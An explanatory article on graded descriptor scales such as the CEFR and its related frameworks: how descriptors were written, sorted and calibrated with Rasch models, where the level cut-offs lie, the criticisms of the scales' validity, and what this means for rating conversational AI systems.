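# Graded capability scales with descriptors for rating conversational AI systems

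## What a descriptor scale is and why one is wanted for conversational AI

A descriptor scale rates ability by levels, each with a few short statements, called descriptors, of what someone at that level can do. The best-known example is the A1 to C2 scale for foreign languages, which schools, employers and examination boards use to turn a test result into something a non-specialist can act on. Researchers and AI developers have since adopted the idea for conversational AI systems, such as chatbots and voice assistants.

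Developers more often report ability as a percentage on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose a customer-service chatbot gets 87 per cent of a benchmark's questions right. Suppose someone has also established that it can settle a billing dispute with a customer who changes the request halfway through, provided the dispute concerns a single invoice.

A buyer can use the percentage to compare two products on the same questions, cheaply and in fairly fine detail. But it gives her little idea how the system will cope with her own customers, because the missing 13 per cent could be scattered slips or every hard dispute in the set. The descriptor is much closer to what she wants to know, and she can use its proviso to decide when to keep a human on the line. For a regulator, a described ability is a more stable basis for a duty than a score that changes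 whenever someone changes the questions. AI developers' capability thresholds, the described levels of dangerous capability at which they commit to stronger safeguards, work on this principle. The person typing to the chatbot mostly wants to know when to give up and ask for a human, and a score of 87 per cent doesn't help with that.

A large advantage of the percentage is that anyone with the questions and the scoring rule can recompute it. Using a descriptor requires somebody to decide what counts as "settling" a dispute, and evidence that the system would do the same with disputes nobody tested. Most of the difficulties with descriptor scales come from these two requirements.

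### The parts of a scale

The Council of Europe's *Common European Framework of Reference for Languages* (CEFR), published in 2001, has all the parts a descriptor scale needs. A companion volume updated and extended its descriptors in 2020.

A scale's construct is the ability or trait that its makers want to measure. For the CEFR it is proficiency in using a language to communicate, which the CEFR divides into four modes: reception, production, interaction and mediation (helping other people to communicate or to understand something, for instance by summarising or translating). It uses these instead of the traditional four skills of listening, speaking, reading and writing, partly on the grounds that interaction is more than reception and production added together. This distinction is useful for conversational AI because a good essay is evidence of a system's ability in production but rather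 weak evidence of its ability in dialogue.

Each category is divided into levels. A level is a band on the scale with its own descriptors and a cut-off at either end, where one level stops and the next begins. The CEFR has six: A1 and A2 for the basic user, B1 and B2 for the independent user, and C1 and C2 for the proficient user. The CEFR compares them to the colours of a rainbow, which people name separately although the spectrum is continuous. In the 2001 edition, the Council of Europe conceded that setting cut-offs is always subjective and invited institutions to divide the same scale more finely if they wished. An evening school, for example, might divide the lowest levels into six steps so that beginners can see their progress. Ability can also extend beyond the ends of the scale. Professional interpreters work well above C2, and according to the CEFR, C2 was never a description of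 the native speaker.

CEFR descriptors are brief (up to 25 words), positively worded, definite, and understandable on their own. Many include a condition, such as the A2 descriptor that says a listener can meet concrete needs "provided people articulate clearly and slowly". Without the condition, it would describe a different ability. Most descriptors were placed on the scale by calibration, in which a Swiss research project in the 1990s estimated the difficulty of each one from teachers' ratings of their own pupils.

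A profile is a set of separate levels, one for each ability. The Council of Europe calls levels a necessary simplification and warns that a simple answer such as "B2" hides a complex profile. Its example is an adult who reads several languages far better than they speak any of them. Two people with the same overall level can therefore be good at different things, and there is no obvious reason to expect machines to have more even profiles.

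Scales also differ in whom they are for. The Council of Europe, following the language-testing researcher Alderson, distinguishes scales that report typical behaviour to users, scales that guide assessors in judging a performance, and scales that help test constructors choose tasks. Assessors need a rubric, a marking guide that describes how well the person performs, while users mostly want to know what the person can do. Earlier versions of the English National Curriculum targets caused problems because they listed what pupils should do with too little detail on how well they should do it. The CEFR's own descriptors are reference material for curricula, and the Council of Europe also describes them as an aid to specifying test content, stating criteria and comparing examinations. They were not intended as a ready-made marking scheme, so asking a human or machine judge to grade with the CEFR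 table puts it to a use meant for other instruments.

### What changes between A2 and B2

The descriptors for spoken interaction give a good idea of what a level means in practice. The comparison below condenses the 2020 wording and the 2001 versions collected in the Council of Europe's *Structured overview of all CEFR scales*. Both columns cover the whole band, including the stronger half that the CEFR marks with a plus.

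| | A2 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Familiar, routine matters of work and free time; predictable everyday situations | A wide range of general, academic, vocational and leisure topics |
| Help needed | The partner helps where necessary and often keeps the conversation going | Regular interaction strains neither side; the speaker can draw others in |
| Spontaneity | Very short utterances, memorised phrases, obvious pauses and false starts | Spontaneous talk with few long pauses and little sign of holding back |
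| Opinion | Likes and dislikes, simple agreement and disagreement | Views that the speaker explains and defends with arguments |

The row on help seems the most informative. An A2 speaker is "rarely able to understand enough to keep conversation going", so the other person keeps it going by slowing down, repeating and guessing. By B2 the two can talk regularly "without imposing strain on either party". Much of the difference between the levels is thus in how much work the partner does, which a test of vocabulary or grammar would not measure.

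The descriptors for obtaining goods and services show the same progression in everyday tasks. At A2 the learner can order a meal. At B1 they can return an unsatisfactory purchase and complain about it, and at B2 they can dispute an undeserved traffic ticket. The Council of Europe describes B2 as quite a break with the levels below, citing effective argument, the ability to hold one's own socially, and a new awareness of one's own mistakes.

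Some of these differences seem unlikely to distinguish current chatbots. A text system does not hesitate while searching for words, so an evaluator will learn little from the descriptors about pauses and false starts. Those about sharing the work of a conversation could be more useful.

### Related scales

Three North American scales follow the same plan. The US government uses the Interagency Language Roundtable's *Language Skill Level Descriptions* (ILR), which have six base levels, usually numbered 0 to 5, and plus levels for people who substantially exceed one level but don't fully meet the next. A working group of government employees revised the descriptions between 2014 and 2021, and the Department of Defense accepted the new version as of May 2022. The National Academies' *Interpreting FSI Test Scores* (2020) reports that most Foreign Service posts with a language requirement set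 it at level 3 in both speaking and reading, and that certification affects an officer's pay and long-term retention.

ACTFL, an American association of language educators, published provisional guidelines in 1982 and removed the provisional label in 1986, when its speaking scale had four major levels. The current edition, ACTFL (2024), has five levels, from Novice to Distinguished, and describes what people can do in real situations without rehearsal. Much of the difference between levels is in how complicated a situation the speaker can handle. In ACTFL's summary, an Intermediate speaker can handle a simple transaction, an Advanced speaker a situation with a complication, and a Superior speaker a linguistically unfamiliar situation.

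Canada's scale grew out of the needs of adult immigrants. The immigration department set up a working group in March 1993 and published a first version in 1996, according to the Government of Canada. The Centre for Canadian Language Benchmarks describes it, in *On CLB*, as 12 reference points along a continuum from basic to advanced, which learners demonstrate through performance tasks. (A "benchmark" in this scale is a level. In AI the word means a test set.)

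The similarity among these scales is only weak evidence that the levels exist independently of the scales, because scale makers read one another's work. The Swiss project behind the CEFR, for example, began with a detailed analysis of existing scales.

### What kind of rating, and how good

A criterion-referenced rating compares a performance with a described standard, while a norm-referenced rating compares it with other people's or systems' performances. The CEFR's criterion is communicative ability in real life, and a learner can reach its B2 level whether or not the rest of the class does. Being in the top tenth of the class, by contrast, depends on how the other students perform. A leaderboard that ranks chatbots by how often users prefer one to another is norm-referenced, so the top chatbot could still be unfit for a given job. A percentage score is neither kind of rating until someone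 specifies a standard or a comparison group.

Task-based rating judges how well someone carries out a realistic task, such as booking a room, whereas other tests count correct answers to isolated questions. According to the Council of Europe, the idea of calibrating "can do" statements to levels came from the training of nurses, where tests had proved little help in assessing trainees. Assessment worked better when an expert nurse observed the trainee systematically, using short descriptions of typical competence at each level.

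Reliability is how far repeated ratings of the same performance agree. Two examiners may listen to the same interview and give it different levels, B1 and B2, perhaps because one is habitually harsher. Testers call this difference rater severity. A model judge, which is a language model that assigns ratings, can have the same problem, and running it again will not reveal an error it makes every time.

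Validity is how well the evidence supports the way people interpret and use a rating. Agreement among raters is not enough, because they can agree perfectly about a task that has little to do with the job. The National Academies, advising the institute that trains American diplomats, separate three things that a label like "level 3" tends to combine. The score is an evaluation of one person's performance on particular tasks. The interpretation generalises from that performance to the person's proficiency outside the test. The use is a decision, such as whether to send the officer to a post. Each step needs its own support, and the general wording of the ILR cannot supply all of it. A diplomat has to make small talk and write informal emails, whereas an intelligence analyst may need different language. Similarly, if a chatbot was rated well on a tutoring test, its owner would need further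 evidence before using it to answer a medical helpline.

### Performance, capability and propensity

Performance is what a system did on a particular test under particular conditions. Capability is what the system can do, which an evaluator has to infer. The inference depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools and other test conditions that the evaluator uses to bring out what the system can do. Propensity is what the system tends to do when it has a choice of behaviours. If the billing chatbot settles 14 of 20 test disputes, that is its performance. With access to the customer's past invoices it might settle 19, in which case the first score understated its capability. In daily service it might also tend to hand out refunds to end awkward conversations, a propensity that neither score measures.

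"Can do" descriptors describe capability. Language testers seldom need to consider how a learner tends to behave, because a French test is still valid if a learner who can be courteous in French chooses to be rude. With a chatbot, how it tends to behave may matter most.

Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky distinguish underlying competence from performance, and treat a test as partial evidence of competence. The Council of Europe instead holds that competence exists only when a person puts it to use. This view is convenient for rating machines because an evaluator need not first settle what, if anything, a language model understands. But predicting from the conversations tested how the model will perform in others is no easier.

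### Whether a level includes the levels below it

Scale makers assume that levels are cumulative, so that an examiner does not have to check every descriptor from the bottom up. In the CEFR (Council of Europe, 2001), a person at B1 can also do whatever the scale lists at A2, and does it better, so A2 provisos such as slow and clear speech apply less or not at all. Descriptors at each level therefore mention only what is new or salient there. In the older wording of the Interagency Language Roundtable scale, each base level likewise implies control of the previous levels' functions and accuracy.

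The assumption is stronger than it looks, but it allows some exceptions. The Council of Europe places a descriptor at the first level where a learner is most likely to manage the task, and accepts that someone with a particular talent or experience may manage it earlier. A learner can also be better at some abilities than others, since the assumption concerns the order of levels within one ability. It would fail if people regularly succeeded at the higher descriptors on a scale and failed at the lower ones.

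The order of the levels is plausible for human learners, because most of them learn to greet people and shop well before they learn to negotiate. A language model has not learned in that sequence. It might argue a compensation claim with some skill and then lose track of a telephone number that the caller has just corrected. If such failures are common, a high level no longer shows that a system can do the simpler tasks below it, and a buyer who relies on the level will misjudge the tasks she did not think to check. Whether they are common is an empirical question that cannot be answered from human scales.

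Two questions remain for conversational AI. The first is whether anyone can build such a scale soundly for machines, with levels that stay in order and raters who agree for good reasons. The second is whether a level on even a sound scale would capture what matters about a system, including how it tends to behave and what harm it could do.

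## How descriptors are written and placed on a scale

Until the 1990s, a single author or a small committee wrote nearly every language scale and decided by intuition which descriptor belonged at which level. North (1996), in *Description and Assessment of Foreign Language Learning Proficiency*, pointed out that this allows two kinds of error. Raters differ in severity, which was already well known, but the scale itself is also wrong if a descriptor is placed at the wrong level. Training raters to agree with one another only makes them repeat this second error more consistently.

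Brian North worked on the Swiss research project that supplied most of the CEFR's descriptors. The team wanted to place each descriptor by estimating its difficulty from data, instead of leaving the placement to its authors. They ran a survey on English in 1994 and a larger one on English, French and German in 1995. Building an equally sound scale for machines would require repeating most of the team's steps or finding substitutes for them.

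### Thurstone's sorting and behaviourally anchored scales

In "Attitudes Can Be Measured" (1928), the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone described how to build a scale of opinions by having readers sort statements into piles, from one extreme to the other. He required that a statement's position not depend on the opinions of the people who sorted it. A pacifist and a general should agree on how warlike a sentence is, even if they disagree about whether it is right. Thurstone wrote, as quoted by North, that a scale must pass this test before anyone can accept it as "more than a description of the people who construct the scale".

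The psychologists Smith and Kendall applied a similar idea to staff appraisal in 1963. They replaced vague labels such as "good" and "fair" with concrete examples of behaviour, called anchors, that each illustrated a point on the rating scale. Psychologists call such scales behaviourally anchored rating scales. Smith and Kendall checked that the examples were clear through a step called retranslation. Judges sorted the shuffled examples by the quality they thought each one illustrated, and the scale makers discarded any that were matched to the wrong quality. North calls the resulting scale arguably the first assessment scale with calibrated descriptors.

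The Swiss team used sorting tasks to remove poor descriptors, but took the difficulty values from ratings of real learners. Sorting shows how people read a statement but not how the statement works when a teacher uses it to judge a pupil. Also, no small group of readers could have represented all the schools, regions and languages that the Swiss scale had to serve.

### Writing and sifting the descriptors

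The project started with definitions from more than forty existing scales, according to its final report for general readers, *«Dans d'autres langues, je suis capable de ...»* (Schneider and North, 2000). Many of these definitions combined several abilities in one sentence. Schneider and North give the example of a person who can exchange information and defend opinions, fluently and without mistakes, in daily life and at work. Some learners will meet only half of that description, so their teacher can't accurately answer either yes or no.

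The team therefore cut such definitions into single statements and gave each a provisional category, such as fluency or turn-taking. They deleted repetitions, negative statements, and statements that made sense only when read with the ones around them. Hardly any existing scale covered communication strategies, such as planning what to say or asking for clarification, so they wrote about 80 new descriptors for these. This produced a pool of about 1,000 descriptors in each of the two years.

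The Swiss descriptors mention what is new and noticeable at each level. They were meant to avoid a style in which each level differs from the next by a single qualifier. North's later chapter, *The CEFR levels and descriptor scales*, gives the example of a five-point scale on which the speaker's choice of words is "fully appropriate" at the top, "mostly appropriate" one step down, and so on. Such a scale describes very little. A teacher can't decide whether "mostly appropriate" applies without seeing the other four points, although North accepts that the scale might work in an examination where the examiners already share a standard.

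One drawback is that a feature may appear at one level and be missing from the next. In 2004, Alderson and colleagues criticized these gaps and noted that the CEFR never defines words like "simple". North replies that definitions belong in a test written for a particular language and group of learners, and that filling the gaps by hand would mean altering empirical results. Some gaps arose because a descriptor written for B2 proved easier than intended and was placed at B1. I think both sides are right for their own purposes, since Alderson's group was trying to write test specifications, which the descriptors were not made for.

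The team then took the pool to 32 workshops with about 250 teachers. In one exercise, teachers watched a video of two learners talking and argued about which was better, while the team noted the terms they used and checked that the pool covered them. In another, which applied Smith and Kendall's retranslation method in a new setting, pairs of teachers sorted 60 to 90 descriptors on strips of paper into three or four labelled envelopes, such as fluency, flexibility and coherence. They put anything unclear or unhelpful in an extra envelope and ticked the descriptors they found especially useful. At later workshops, teachers sorted the remaining descriptors into piles, as Thurstone's readers had done, first by low, middle and high difficulty and then into six bands. The team rejected descriptors that different pairs placed at different levels.

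The descriptors that survived were short, definite and self-contained, as CEFR descriptors are meant to be. Schneider and North add that the teachers disliked negative wording, but that positive wording is difficult at the lowest levels, where it is tempting to list what is missing.

### Teachers rate their own learners

The team put the best descriptors into questionnaires of 50, each aimed at a different range of ability. There were seven in 1994 and four in 1995, plus a fifth at a very high level that yielded too little data for a satisfactory analysis. Each teacher chose ten learners from a class and rated them on every descriptor, using this scale:

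- 0: beyond the learner's capabilities
- 1: yes, in favourable circumstances, such as with time to think and a helpful partner
- 2: yes, in normal circumstances and without support
- 3: yes, even in difficult circumstances, such as with an uncooperative partner
- 4: clearly below the learner's level

The scale makes "can do" more definite than a yes or no, since it separates learners who can buy a train ticket only if the clerk is patient from those who can do so even if the clerk is impatient. But the ratings record what the teacher expected of the learner, which may not match the learner's real competence.

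About 100 teachers and 1,000 learners took part in 1994, and about 190 teachers and 1,700 learners in 1995. Their ratings were not directly comparable. For example, a teacher of beginners in Geneva and a teacher of advanced students in Zurich rated different learners with different questionnaires, and one teacher may have been much stricter than the other. To build a single scale from these ratings, the team needed a statistical model that could separate a descriptor's difficulty from the learner's ability and the teacher's strictness.

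### The Rasch model and rater severity

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the basic model in 1960. For a question with a yes or no answer, it is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = B − D

Here P is the probability of a "yes", B is the learner's ability and D is the difficulty of the descriptor. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a "yes" is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent when ability is one logit above difficulty, and to 88 per cent when it is two logits above. Because ability and difficulty share a unit, one analysis can place learners and descriptors on the same scale.

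Ratings by teachers need two more terms. The many-facet model, which Linacre published in 1989, is

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = B − D − C − F(k)

P(k) is the probability of a given rating, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the rating just below it. C is the rater's severity, and F(k) is the step difficulty, or how hard it is to get from the lower rating to the higher. The Swiss team fitted this model with a program called Facets. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes each rater as an independent expert with a particular severity, rather than a "scoring machine". The analysis estimates how strict each rater is and allows for it, so raters don't have to be equally strict.

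Suppose a learner of ability 1.0 is rated "yes" or "no" on a descriptor of difficulty 0.2. A yes/no rating has only one step, so the step's difficulty can be counted as part of the descriptor's. If the rater's severity is 0.5, the log-odds of a "yes" are 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3. The odds are then e^0.3, or about 1.35 to 1, and the chance of a "yes" is 1.35 / 2.35, or 57 per cent. If the rater's severity is −0.5, the log-odds are 1.3, the odds are about 3.67 to 1, and the chance is 79 per cent. An average rater, whose severity is 0 by the convention that Winsteps describes, would say "yes" 69 per cent of the time.

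So the same learner's chance on the same descriptor varies by 22 percentage points depending on the rater. The two raters are one logit apart, and the bands on the Swiss scale are about one logit wide, so without a correction, the choice of rater could move a learner by a whole band. The same arithmetic applies to people or models who rate a chatbot's conversations.

On the 0 to 4 scale, the difficulty of each step also matters. Suppose the step from 2 ("normal circumstances") to 3 ("difficult circumstances") has a difficulty of 1.1. For the same learner and descriptor and an average rater, the log-odds of a 3 rather than a 2 are 1.0 − 0.2 − 1.1 = −0.3. If the rating is either a 2 or a 3, the chance of a 3 is about 43 per cent.

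The model assumes that all the descriptors measure one ability. A descriptor "misfits" when its ratings do not follow the pattern expected from the other ratings, for instance when weaker learners often get a "yes" and stronger ones a "no". The descriptor may be vague, or it may be a good measure of something else. The model works badly at the extremes. If a learner gets the top rating on everything, there is no way to estimate from the data how far their ability exceeds what the questionnaire can measure. The team removed a fair number of learners for this reason.

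### Linking the questionnaires and the teachers

Each questionnaire, if analysed alone, has its own zero point. The team linked them with anchor items, which are descriptors that appear in more than one questionnaire. (These are different from Smith and Kendall's anchors, which illustrate a point on a rating scale.)

Suppose a descriptor about making a complaint has a value of 1.2 logits on an easy questionnaire, where it is one of the harder items, and −0.8 on a difficult one, where it is one of the easier items. Because the descriptor is the same, the zero of the difficult questionnaire must lie 2.0 logits above the zero of the easy one. Adding 2.0 to every value on the difficult questionnaire puts both on one scale. With several anchors, an analyst can check that they give roughly the same shift. An anchor that gives a very different shift is unstable, probably because teachers read it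 differently in the two settings, and analysts usually stop using it as a link.

The team linked the two years in the same way. Of the 170 descriptors in the 1995 survey, 70 came from the 1994 survey, which let the team place the 1995 descriptors on the 1994 scale.

Anchor items link descriptors, but they can't show whether a teacher's high ratings reflect a good class or a generous teacher. To distinguish the two, the team showed several teachers the same video recordings of learners from the survey and asked them to rate the learners on 12 suitable descriptors. A teacher who rates a learner lower than the others do is probably strict, and the analysis can raise her own pupils' values accordingly.

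North and Jones (2009), in *Further Material on Maintaining Standards across Languages, Contexts and Administrations*, recommend the same kind of linking for examinations. They compare points on such a scale to the numbers on a thermometer, which mean the same thing each time, so users gradually learn what each one implies. With an unlinked test, users have to interpret the scores afresh each time. North and Jones also advise choosing anchors that fit the model well and work the same way in all the main groups of test takers.

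### What the scale could and could not hold

The finished scale has 294 descriptors and spans more than 10 logits. The lowest descriptor, at −5.68, is using basic greetings and words such as "yes", "no" and "please", and the highest, at 4.68, is a good command of idioms and colloquialisms with an awareness of their connotations. The team deliberately put descriptors with very similar content on different questionnaires, and these tended to come out next to each other on the scale.

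North's chapter also points to a steady progression in content, from the very slow, careful and repeated speech that an A1 learner needs to the ordinary standard speech that a B2 learner can follow even in a noisy place. This is encouraging, but some of the progression follows from the wording, since any teacher will rate a descriptor as easier if it includes "provided people speak slowly".

The reading descriptors did not fit on the main scale. North suspected that they were behaving differently from the rest, and when he analysed them alone, they formed a much shorter scale. If he had left them in the main analysis, it would have underestimated the difficulty of the most advanced ones. Native and non-native teachers of the language also seemed to mean slightly different things by "understand" when the text was literary or complex. The team therefore calibrated reading separately, with listening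 descriptors as anchors. Even then, every descriptor for reading literature misfitted, so the team dropped them all.

Other groups of descriptors failed for various reasons:

- Descriptors of socio-cultural competence misfitted, perhaps because they were vague and perhaps because knowing a society's customs is a different ability from knowing its language.
- Descriptors about needing help from the other speaker were negative by nature. They worked better as provisos at the end of a positive statement.
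- Descriptors of telephoning, formal meetings and presentations asked teachers about activities that they had seldom seen their pupils perform, so the teachers had to guess.

The last failure could recur in other uses of the method, because raters can only calibrate descriptors of things they have had a chance to observe. Someone who has only used a chatbot for homework questions would struggle to judge whether it could handle a negotiation.

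### How stable the results were

The project's best-known statistic, a correlation of 0.992, is easy to misread. It is the correlation between two sets of difficulty values for the same 108 listening and speaking descriptors, both calibrated from the 1995 ratings. North used those ratings alone for one set, and for the other he fixed 62 anchor items at their 1994 difficulty values.

North later shortens this to a correlation between the 1994 and 1995 scales, which makes the two sets of values sound more independent than they were. Descriptors without a fixed value took their difficulty from the same ratings in both analyses, so their two values could not differ much. North had also already removed 8 of the 70 anchors because their values were unstable. The result is still good evidence that the anchors kept their positions on the scale under very different conditions. The 1994 values came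 from 100 teachers of English using English wording, while most of the teachers in 1995 taught French or German and used translations, and the questionnaires were made up differently.

Almost thirty years later, Jones and Harding (2023) carried out a more independent check in *Replicating the validation of the CEFR illustrative descriptors*. They recruited 492 teachers in over 40 countries. Each teacher rated two learners on 40 descriptors drawn at random from a pool of 368, and some also rated written work by other teachers' learners. The new difficulty values correlated with North's at 0.86. When Jones and Harding anchored their scale to his, most descriptors fell at their published level or an adjacent one. That is a good result for a new population of teachers, although counting adjacent levels is generous on a six-level scale. Many teachers today also know the CEFR well and may remember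 where it places a descriptor.

The learners' levels were less reliable. Many teachers in the Swiss surveys used the descriptors to rank their pupils against each other, reasoning that if one pupil had a 2, a weaker one should get a 1. This greatly exaggerated the range of ability in a class. According to North, it had little or no effect on the difficulty of the descriptors, presumably because a teacher who spreads her pupils out does so on every descriptor, which does not change their order. But it seriously distorted the values for individual learners. The team estimated the exaggeration from the spread of ratings within classes and corrected for it. North considered the class averages much more reliable than the full range within each class.

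Self-assessment also gave what North called disappointing results. Among the 208 learners with usable self-ratings and teacher ratings, the two correlated at only 0.386. Part of the problem was technical, since only 11 or 12 of the original 20 self-assessment items remained after the analysis. North added that the correlation does not show whether the learners or the teachers were right. The project was thus much better at ordering descriptors than at placing individual learners on the scale.

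### Where one level stops and the next begins

Calibration gives an ordered list of descriptors with a number beside each, but someone still has to choose the cut-offs between levels. North quotes the measurement specialists Wright and Grosse, who wrote that no measuring system can decide for us when "short" becomes "tall".

The Swiss team divided its scale into ten bands by going back and forth between several considerations. It marked out units of roughly equal size, looked for jumps in content and gaps between clusters of descriptors, and compared the content with existing examinations and Council of Europe specifications. It also considered the level each descriptor was originally intended for. North argues that the number of bands was far from arbitrary, because the reliability of the data limits how many levels they can support, the intervals were almost equal, and the content within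 each band was coherent. These are good reasons to think that ten bands are workable, but they do not show that nine or eleven would have been wrong.

The table gives the lower cut-off of each band and its place in the CEFR.

| Swiss band | Lower cut-off (logits) | CEFR level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tourist | −5.39 | Below A1 |
| 2. Breakthrough | −4.29 | A1 |
| 3. Waystage | −3.23 | A2 |
| 4. Waystage Plus | −2.21 | A2+ |
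| 5. Threshold | −1.23 | B1 |
| 6. Threshold Plus | −0.26 | B1+ |
| 7. Vantage | 0.72 | B2 |
| 8. Vantage Plus | 1.74 | B2+ |
| 9. Effectiveness | 2.80 | C1 |
| 10. Mastery | 3.90 | C2 |

The CEFR turned ten bands into six levels by leaving the Tourist band below A1 and treating the three "plus" bands as the upper halves of A2, B1 and B2. Schneider and North acknowledge that six was a postulate, justified by politics, history and the need to respect existing systems. Several levels were older than the data. C2 goes back to a Cambridge examination of 1913 and B2 to another of 1939, while B1 and A2 correspond to specifications the Council of Europe drew up in the 1970s. Having few levels also makes it easier to compare countries.

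As a result, the six levels are unequal in width. A2, B1 and B2 each cover about two logits, while A1 and C1 cover about one. Moving from the bottom of B1 to the bottom of B2 is therefore nearly twice as large a step as moving from the bottom of A1 to the bottom of A2. Numbering the levels from 1 to 6 and averaging them loses this information.

C2, the top level of the scale, has the weakest empirical support. The analysis calibrated only six descriptors at that level, and most of the others were written by intuition. An evaluator who places a learner or a chatbot at C2 therefore relies mainly on descriptors whose difficulty has not been measured.

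Placing descriptors on a scale also requires deciding how reliably someone at a level should succeed. The usual Rasch convention places a descriptor at the point where a learner has a 50 per cent chance of success. North and Jones object that this is too low a standard for saying that a test candidate has achieved a level, because a candidate exactly at the B1 cut-off would have an even chance on the easiest B1 item and a worse chance on all the others. They suggest a higher probability, such as 80 per cent. Raising the requirement from 50 to 80 per cent moves the cut-off up by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4 logits, which is more than a whole band if bands are one logit wide. A claim that a person or system "is at B1" is therefore incomplete unless it states the probability of success it assumes.

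### Later descriptors for mediation and pronunciation

The Swiss project produced no descriptors for mediation, the CEFR's fourth mode of communication. The Council of Europe commissioned a set in 2013, and *Developing CEFR illustrative descriptors of aspects of mediation* (North, 2016) describes how North's group made them. The group had few existing scales to split into descriptors, so it instead collected relevant behaviours from publications on teaching, culture and social mediation, edited them into descriptors, and then drafted more for the missing levels, usually the lower ones.

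About 990 people at 137 institutes sorted 472 draft descriptors into categories, much as the Swiss teachers had done with their envelopes. They also judged whether each descriptor was clear, useful for teaching and true to real language use. The group expected a score of 70 per cent on each criterion and dropped any descriptor that 16 per cent of respondents wanted removed.

In the next phase, 1,294 people from 45 countries read 426 descriptors and said at which of the ten bands a person could do what each one described. North had planned this only as a rough sorting exercise, but at least 151 people replied for every scale, so the group ran a Rasch analysis on the answers, using 20 original CEFR descriptors as anchors. They calibrated 192 descriptors this way.

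The last phase was closer to the Swiss method. Respondents thought of someone they knew well, possibly themselves, and rated that person from 0 to 4 on each descriptor. The group received 3,503 usable responses and ended up with 395 calibrated descriptors.

In the Swiss project, a descriptor's difficulty came from ratings of learners, and opinions about its level served only as a filter. For the 192 mediation descriptors, the difficulty values came from such opinions, collected in the middle phase. The later ratings of real people did not fully correct this, because 62 of the 74 anchors that tied them to the CEFR scale came from the opinion phase and only 12 from the original descriptors. North found the agreement between the new and old descriptors remarkable, given that twenty years had passed and the abilities were so different. Some agreement was to be expected, though, because the people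 who assigned the levels had just done exercises to familiarise themselves with the CEFR.

Pronunciation was harder because its original descriptors had misfitted in the Swiss analysis. Piccardo and North (2017), in *Developing phonology descriptors for the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR)*, blame the misfit on the implicitly negative idea that less accent is better. The published scale also jumped from occasional mispronunciation at B1 to a "clear, natural" pronunciation at B2. The B2 descriptor had a measured difficulty of 2.53, close to the C1 cut-off. The new descriptors put intelligibility first and explicitly allowed for an accent at any level.

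About 250 people checked the draft descriptors. Then 272 respondents assigned 34 descriptors to levels and used 27 of them to rate learners on video. The video task produced 872 sets of ratings, and the team excluded about 200 for misfit. Only one original CEFR descriptor was available as an anchor, so the team added three adapted from Cambridge examination criteria and fixed each of these at the midpoint of its intended band. With so few anchors, the link to the Swiss scale was fairly weak. As a check, five team members independently marked the cut-offs on an unanchored version of the scale. All five agreed on three of the five boundaries, four agreed on the boundary between A1 and A2, and only the one between C1 and C2 needed discussion.

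Statements about accent came out easier than intended, apparently because respondents still expected people at the C levels to have no accent. Piccardo and North kept two of these statements at the intended level, although the data placed them lower, and rewrote others, because research shows that many highly proficient speakers keep an accent. For 20 descriptors, all or most of the evidence agreed with the intended level. Five others clearly came out at different levels, and the team rewrote them completely to make the finished scale coherent. Piccardo and North write that deciding on the final level was "as always, a question of judgement".

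## Whether the levels describe real competence

The Swiss project and Jones and Harding's replication show that teachers in many countries put the descriptors in much the same order. This agreement does not establish that a learner rated B2 can do what the B2 descriptors list, because teachers might share a mistaken picture of how learners speak. Berger (2016), in *Rating scales for assessing academic speaking*, points out that if every rater is too lenient, reliability statistics will still be high.

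### What counts as evidence

Validating a scale takes both agreement and a comparison of its descriptors with what learners actually say and write. If the scale makers claim that B1 speakers often pause to plan their grammar, recordings of B1 speakers should contain such pauses. Scale makers also assume that each level builds on the ones below it, and this order needs checking against learners' performances. An institution that bases a decision on a level needs evidence that the level predicts the relevant outcome, such as whether a student can follow lectures.

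The CEFR's defenders accept this standard. In a passage that the Council of Europe reprints, North complains that language testers have been reluctant to face "the fundamental problem in language test validity", showing that a result has a particular meaning in real-world language use. He presents the CEFR as a way to help with this problem.

### Fulcher's criticism and North's reply

The language-testing researcher Glenn Fulcher has criticised the CEFR since 2004. In *The reification of the Common European Framework of Reference* (2010), he objects that the Swiss team placed descriptors on the scale because teachers' judgements of their difficulty fitted a statistical model, and that nobody analysed samples of learners' language. Wisniewski (2018) reports in *The Empirical Validity of the Common European Framework of Reference Scales* that North himself has called the result "scaled teacher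 perceptions". Fulcher slightly overstates the contrast between teachers' judgements and learners' language, since the teachers were rating real pupils, but their impressions could still differ from what a transcript would show.

Fulcher also objects that no theory of language, or of how people learn it, guided the choice of descriptors. He calls the results "Frankenstein scales" because the team assembled them from parts of older ones. He therefore thinks nobody can treat the order of the descriptors as the order in which people learn. A Rasch analysis can show that a single number per learner accounts for the ratings reasonably well, but several distinct abilities that usually improve together could produce the same result.

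Fulcher's main example is the CEFR's scale for obtaining goods and services. At A2 a learner can "ask for and provide" everyday goods and services, which, read literally, means serving customers in a shop as well as buying things there. Travel agents appear only at B1, so a reader can't tell whether learners first become able to deal with them at that level. Like Alderson's group, Fulcher complains of undefined words. He blames the method, because the ratings determined where each descriptor went and nobody analysed what buying and selling involve.

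The "reification" in Fulcher's title means treating an abstraction as a real thing. The Swiss team chose its cut-offs partly by convention, but once a ministry has made B1 a condition of citizenship, officials and teachers may start to think of B1 as a natural stage that every learner passes through. Fulcher thinks policy makers easily move from asking what a level requires to declaring that some job or visa requires that level, usually without research to support the change.

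North, in *The CEFR Renewed* (2020), replies that the framework is an aid to reflection and should not be applied as a standard. He considers the focus on levels one of the most misunderstood points about the CEFR, because no two learners are at A2 for exactly the same reasons. According to Fulcher, North and Schneider admitted in 1998 that the scales were essentially atheoretical, although Wisniewski adds that North tried to relate the scales' categories to existing models of proficiency.

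Deygers, Zeidler and colleagues (2017), in *One Framework to Unite Them All?*, mention a growing body of research that supports the CEFR for particular languages. Such research often starts with texts that raters have already placed at B1 or B2 and looks for linguistic features that distinguish the two groups. Wisniewski points out that this work helps validate the ratings but takes the scale for granted.

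Fulcher and North disagree less than the tone of their debate suggests, since Fulcher also thinks the CEFR can be a useful source of ideas for someone starting to design a test. North's defence works well for the document but is less help to an applicant rejected by a university for lacking B2, because she is no better off for knowing that its authors never meant the levels to be used that way.

### Range, quality and intellectual ability

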